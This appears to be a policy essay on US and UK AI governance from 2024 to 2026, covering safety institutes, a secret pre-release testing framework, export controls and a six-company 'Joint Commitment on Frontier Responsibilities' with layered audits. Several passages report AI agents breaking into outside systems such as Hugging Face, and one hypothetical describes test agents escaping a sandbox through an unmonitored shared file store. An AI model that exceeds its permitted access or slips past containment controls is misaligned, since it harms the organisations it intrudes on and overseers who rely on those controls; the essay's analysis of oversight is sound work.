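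In April 2024, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas appointed 22 people to an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. Thirteen ran companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the heads of Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent. The others included civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials. Mayorkas chaired the board, and its members helped draft its main document.

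The board produced a voluntary framework, published in November 2024, that divided responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Two months later the new administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, and the chief executives on the board either could not prevent this or did not try. The board had existed for about nine months, too short a time to show whether infrastructure operators would follow its advice.

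### New names and narrower aims

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The American institute's stated aims also changed, as NIST's announcements from before and after the renaming show.

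| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the tests | Safety, "across a range of risk areas" | Capabilities and national security |
| Role towards companies | Partner in research, offering feedback on safety | Industry's main point of contact in government |
| Other countries | Close work with the UK institute | Understanding the state of international AI competition |
| The word "safety" | Throughout | Absent |

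When the British government's AI institute dropped some harms from its work, researchers who study discrimination lost more than those who study weapons or cyberattacks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be signalling that bias was no longer a priority. He said it was unclear who would address the harms that the government's institute was dropping.

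Ministers announced both changes, and no public document shows a developer asking for the new names. The closest is OpenAI's March 2025 comment on the AI Action Plan, which suggested "reimagining" the US institute as part of a single point of contact with government for AI companies. Lutnick gave CAISI much the same role three months later. This could reflect OpenAI's influence, but a business-friendly administration might easily have had the idea itself, and Lutnick's complaint about censorship was the president's own theme. Kyle announced the UK change days after Vance's speech in Paris, so relations with Washington are at least as likely an explanation as lobbying.

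### The order of June 2026

The US arrangement changed again after April 2026, when Anthropic warned that its new model, Mythos, was very good at finding security flaws in software and strictly limited its release. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave officials 60 days to do two things.

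First, they had to create a classified way of measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. Second, they had to "design a voluntary framework with AI developers". Under this framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The government and the developer then choose those partners together. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence.

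The instruction to design the framework with developers gave companies a part in drafting it, so this process fits the definition of a co-convened forum more clearly than the testing agreements do. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days for review.

The order did not give companies everything they wanted. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* asked for federal testing that would strengthen CAISI, but the order gives the main decisions to security agencies and does not name CAISI. A week after Trump signed it, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI could continue testing, but the pause took away its main way of telling the public what it found.

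### Export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign users from Anthropic's two strongest models. These were Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only that week. The department feared that users could get around the safety guardrails. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, and later made changes to meet the objections, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). The models returned on 1 July.

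OpenAI was more cautious, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman publicly called this "bad news". The broad launch came only after the administration approved it in July.

The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the result as "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Safety may not have been the only motive, because the administration already had a quarrel with Anthropic. According to Gizmodo, it had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year for refusing to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". But Anthropic had argued that government should be able to block unsafe releases, and even critics of how the government acted accept that a model this good at hacking might justify intervention. The government has published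 no test results that would settle the question.

### A framework that companies could read but not copy

The White House finished the framework on time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to The Next Web. On 4 August, officials showed the final version to a group of companies that included Microsoft, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), and Nvidia, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). Those present could not scan or photograph the document, so they have had to rely largely on memory.

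The known details of the framework come from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict employees' access and log everyone who used it. Several officials would conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

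The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. That suits Nvidia, whose chief executive had met Trump and Lutnick the week before and has campaigned against restrictions on open models. But the administration had promoted open models since its AI Action Plan of July 2025, so it needed little persuading. The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most for models that developers cannot recall.

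The draft also has no process for telling the public about incidents that happen before a model's release. Axios reported this gap in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Companies had sent back edits, but nobody has published the draft or the edits, so it is impossible to tell whether they asked for the omission.

The secrecy divided the industry. Firms without an invitation might not volunteer for a review they knew nothing about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics warned the government might be deciding who gets a head start. In August, senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026) that testing frontier models needed a public framework set in law. Then, in a letter that Semafor obtained, more than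 two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text of its AI framework.

On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It argued in its motion that the matter was urgent partly because Congress was debating legal protections that a related information-sharing scheme depended on (Protect Democracy, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). On 30 October the government answered that it would release nothing.

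The refusal did reveal a little, because the government had to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. One record is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, naming the partners cleared to use a model before release. The government treats the names as confidential because it derived them from customer lists the companies submitted. The messages start on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release, so officials were already approving companies' customers more than a month before the rules for doing so were finished.

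### Licensing in practice

In *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, and had already made the argument in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Once the government had forced one company's models offline, a rival that received a "request" to limit its release had good reason to comply and then wait for approval, even though no single step amounts to a licence. Conner worries that an administration could secretly favour a friendly company or give a political ally early access to a powerful model.

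Government contracts could have a similar effect without any threat. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that federal buyers can require what the order leaves optional. A developer that wants to sell to the government might have to go through the review.

"Licensing" fairly describes what OpenAI and Anthropic experienced in June and July, but it describes the framework as a whole less well. A licence normally has published conditions and a right of appeal, and it applies to everyone who wants to sell the product. Here, many companies with less advanced systems appear to fall outside the framework, and open models are exempt. Conner also lists basic questions that remain unsettled, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

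### Testing by consent

An institute that needs a developer's permission to test a model has a reason to soften its criticism, because the developer could deny it access to the next model after a harsh public report. The institute's staff may also come to see the developer's engineers as colleagues. CAISI's published work is consistent with this concern. One of its most critical reports, in autumn 2025, was about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download and test without permission. But the administration also wanted to show that American models were better, which explains the report equally well. Because most results for American models are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI has softened its criticism of them.

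There is firmer evidence that a developer can withhold a model. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations without first giving it to the UK institute, which would receive it later. eWeek noted that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the company to change its safeguards before launch. This may not have been entirely Anthropic's choice, given the uncertainty about sharing models abroad. Either way, the UK institute could not insist on testing the model before release, although it had worked closely with the company a year earlier.

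In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department acted against one of CAISI's closest partners, and the company changed its models. This counts against the idea that governments won't confront companies they depend on for access. But the department used export law, and CAISI had no publicly known part in the decision. The people who understood the models worked in a different office from the people who could stop a release, whereas the FDA both reviews a drug's trial data and decides whether it can be sold.

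Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has proposed joining the two functions in an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Companies would have a significant say in its reviews. Bloomberg notes that the plan resembles one from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Bessent's regulator might make more consistent decisions than the government did in June, but it would also give developers a formal role in judging their own models, which they do not have under the testing agreements.

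Compulsory testing can also discourage cooperation. OpenAI showed British testers its unfinished safeguards and took a day to fix the problems CAISI found, partly because neither institute could punish it for the results. A developer that fears losing its product for weeks may hand over the model and little else.

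## White House agreements with AI companies, 2023 and 2026

Each testing agreement covers a single developer, and outsiders seldom see its terms. But the White House has twice agreed on a short public text with several developers at once. In July 2023, under President Joe Biden, seven companies made eight promises about safety. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump in which they promised four layers of controls and audits. No law enforces either text. Companies had a larger role in the second, because the head of Meta reportedly drafted it and the signatories are writing the standards that will specify what it requires.

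### The eight promises of 2023

Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May 2023. On 21 July the White House announced commitments from those four companies and from Amazon, Inflection and Meta. Eight others, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The government hosted the talks, chose the companies and published the commitments. It released no drafts, so outsiders cannot tell which side proposed which commitment.

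| Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Test models for misuse, harm to society and national security risks, with help from outside experts | Descriptions of the tests, if the company publishes them |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | Membership of a joint body, but not what members tell each other |
| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Very little |
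| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | Whether a reporting channel or reward scheme exists |
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | Whether the labels or watermarks work |
| Publish what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | The published reports |
| Prioritise research on bias, privacy and other harms to society | Published papers, but not their share of the budget |
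| Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | Almost any project would count |

The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023. The companies intended their promises to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero there, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

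A zero does not prove that a company's security was poor, since the company may guard its weights well without saying how. Some of the promises also fitted some signatories badly, such as Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and Salesforce, which sells business software. Nor does a high score prove that a company is safe. OpenAI did best on disclosure, and less than a year later its agents broke into Hugging Face. Wang's team recommend that companies publish evidence of compliance that others can verify, which seems right, because a promise that nobody can check gives the public little reason for confidence.

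The 2023 promises led to a binding rule. In October that year, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump repealed the order on the first day of his second term (ABC News, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026), so the requirement lasted less than fifteen months.

### Who drafted the 2026 accord

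By September 2026, developers had disclosed several cases of their models entering other organisations' systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports four at Anthropic and others at Meta and OpenAI. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading firms to slow down. According to Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says AI leaders 'have to self-police' AI technology*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also wanted to let safety measures catch up. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia played down fears of runaway AI.

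The text apparently came from Zuckerberg, who was in the second camp. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about the pact at a White House state dinner the week before the signing. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that he pitched the idea at the dinner, which was for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the accord. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. Without a published draft, it is impossible to tell how much the White House or the other companies changed the text.

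The signing followed a lunch at the White House. Kinnard's guest list includes Trump, Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Huang, Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, also attended, and all six signed. Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of his company SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon had made the 2023 promises but did not sign, although Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, were at the lunch.

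Kinnard names no independent safety researcher, union or rights group at the lunch. Besides safety, the meeting covered data centres. Trump said the executives had agreed to do more for communities that oppose new ones, such as supporting local schools or lowering energy costs. The government hosted the meeting and chose the guests, and a company supplied the draft. This makes the accord, along with the testing framework that officials had designed with developers earlier in the year, the clearest case of a jointly run forum in American AI policy.

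### The four layers

The accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is 308 words long. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or paraphrases most of it. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence", his new name for AI.

| Layer | What each company promised | What the text leaves open |
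|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and to keep them from hacking other systems | Which controls are good enough |
| Internal team | To have staff check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes problems | Whether the team can delay a model |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | Who is qualified, and what counts as independent |
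| Board committee | To have independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors and see that the company fixes problems | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

The accord's layers of checks resemble those for company accounts. A business listed on a US stock exchange has internal financial controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress strengthened this arrangement with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a public body to inspect auditors, stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to their clients, and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. The accord has none of these legal supports.

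The accord is narrower than the 2023 promises but stronger in one respect. None of its layers deals with bias, privacy or AI-generated images, and none requires a company to publish anything about its models. The companies say the layers will give the public confidence, but the reports go to directors. In 2023 companies promised only to have outsiders help test their models, whereas under the accord an outsider is supposed to check the company's whole system of controls, and named directors have to deal with the findings. The accord also covers models that break into other people's systems during training or testing, which had just happened.

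### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord had no enforcement mechanisms. Asked about misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors.

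As Duball points out, he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was meant to enforce the facial recognition code. A signatory that publicly promises an independent audit and then does not commission one might face an FTC case for deceiving the public. But the wording is so broad that the FTC would find it hard to prove a company had broken a promise, except perhaps on the plainest points.

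The companies still face legal risk. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic told prospective investors to expect "significant and unpredictable legal claims". In these cases, a judge will have to decide how older laws apply to an agent that acted without instructions. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers were the only way to reduce the harm (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

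Congress was not about to pass those rules. Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made the House's earlier report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Trump had said that morning that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Given these views, he was unlikely to have proposed penalties himself, which weakens any claim that Zuckerberg's draft talked him out of regulation. The draft more likely gave an administration that wanted no new rules something to announce, and determined which safety measures the announcement included.

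### What the companies disagreed about

Despite the signatures, company leaders disagreed. Huang told reporters that the developers were "moving together as one", but Amodei said after the same lunch that the technology "has very real risks" and that ways of dealing with them were "still under discussion".

Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as finished. Zuckerberg also told reporters "this is a start", though he and Amodei had been arguing for opposite things all month. Amodei wanted leading firms to develop their models more slowly, and the accord does not address pace. The company heads could all accept audits of their own controls, but they could not have agreed on a common limit on the pace of development, much as the Senate's guests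 in 2023 could not have agreed on licences.

ABC News reports that some critics thought the calls for a slowdown were meant to win over investors before the companies' stock market listings and to prepare for the midterm elections. This is possible, since a company gives up less by issuing a manifesto than by halting a product. But OpenAI did stop the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the lunch. The New York Times, however, reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company's public position may therefore be a poor guide to what happens inside it, and the people who run safety tests may disagree with their own chief executive more than with a rival's safety staff.

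The two camps also had different commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to all the developers, so slower development would have reduced its sales without giving it safer products in return. Meta was behind its competitors on most rankings in 2026, and a slowdown that kept companies in their existing positions would have made it harder to catch up. An interest in growth is therefore easier to see in Huang's and Zuckerberg's case than in Amodei's, though this does not show that Huang or Zuckerberg was insincere.

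### The task force and its deadlines

Trump first spoke of a committee of about ten people and said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by government officials. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC would head it. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the auditing of listed companies, so he knows the model the four layers resemble. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the defence department and Scott Kupor, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

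The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run the working group on the accord. Michael is building a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

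At that meeting the task force also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Safety researchers would have chosen much the same list, which omits discrimination and job losses. The choice of authors also matters, because Trump's science and technology advisers include the head of Andreessen Horowitz, according to ABC News, and his firm invests in AI companies.

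The accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the task force met the six companies again, and the White House published deadlines that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
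| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

The plans should cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). These commitments are much easier to check than the accord, since by January anyone can ask a company for the name of its auditor. They are still voluntary, and the last one is only an aim. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and no company has agreed to publish the findings.

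### Who writes the standards

Under the accord, the companies meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices, and under the December timetable each company has to put its own minimum standards in place. Clayton's working group may comment on these standards or press for stricter ones, but the government has not said that it will write or approve them.

Under the accord, an auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a developer's standard requires software that blocks test agents from the internet and records every attempt to connect. The auditor finds that the software is running, the records are complete and the alerts reach the right staff, and accurately reports that the controls work. But the agents can still reach the outside through a shared file store that nobody thought to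 include in the standard. An auditor allowed to judge the standard itself might have looked for other ways out.

Companies hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor could be drawn into writing the rules it will later check. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, warns against that kind of overlap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods and an independent check on the auditors' work.

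Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms like hers, but the accord's text plainly shows the gap. Drug companies had a similar choice when they checked the short cancer test in mice, and they picked substances that regulators would not have picked. The EU's Code of Practice also lets a company choose its evaluator, but the AI Office can demand information and impose fines if the evaluation looks poor. The US accord doesn't give any official even the right to read the auditor's report.

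One weakness of the internal team is that its members work for the company they are checking. In October, three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI may give a different account of the dismissals. David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, told ABC News that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". The reported warnings before the Hugging Face break-in suggest that a team can find a problem and still fail to get it fixed. The accord's remedy is the board committee, which will help only if the team can reach the directors without going through the executives it is criticising.

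### Speed, and a base for later law

The accord's defenders have a good case on speed. About a week passed between the dinner and the signing, and the companies had deadlines nine weeks later. The EU's Code took more than nine months from its opening meeting to the final text, and Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered.

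The agreement moved quickly partly because it asked for little that was new. NPR notes that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them before. All the signatories except Nvidia had committed in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Even so, the timetable is slow compared with the technology. Robinson pointed out that new generations of models now arrive within weeks, while the deadline for minimum standards falls four months after the signing.

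The second argument for the accord is that it could lead to legislation. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Once six leading developers have auditors and board committees, they will find it hard to tell Congress that such requirements are unworkable. But a law based on the accord might let companies write their own standards, as California's law did after the Seoul summit.

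Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, is sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", because the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. The task force will have little evidence to answer him before its 120 days end, because the companies' board committees are due to meet for the first time less than two weeks earlier and the auditors may not have reported anything by then.
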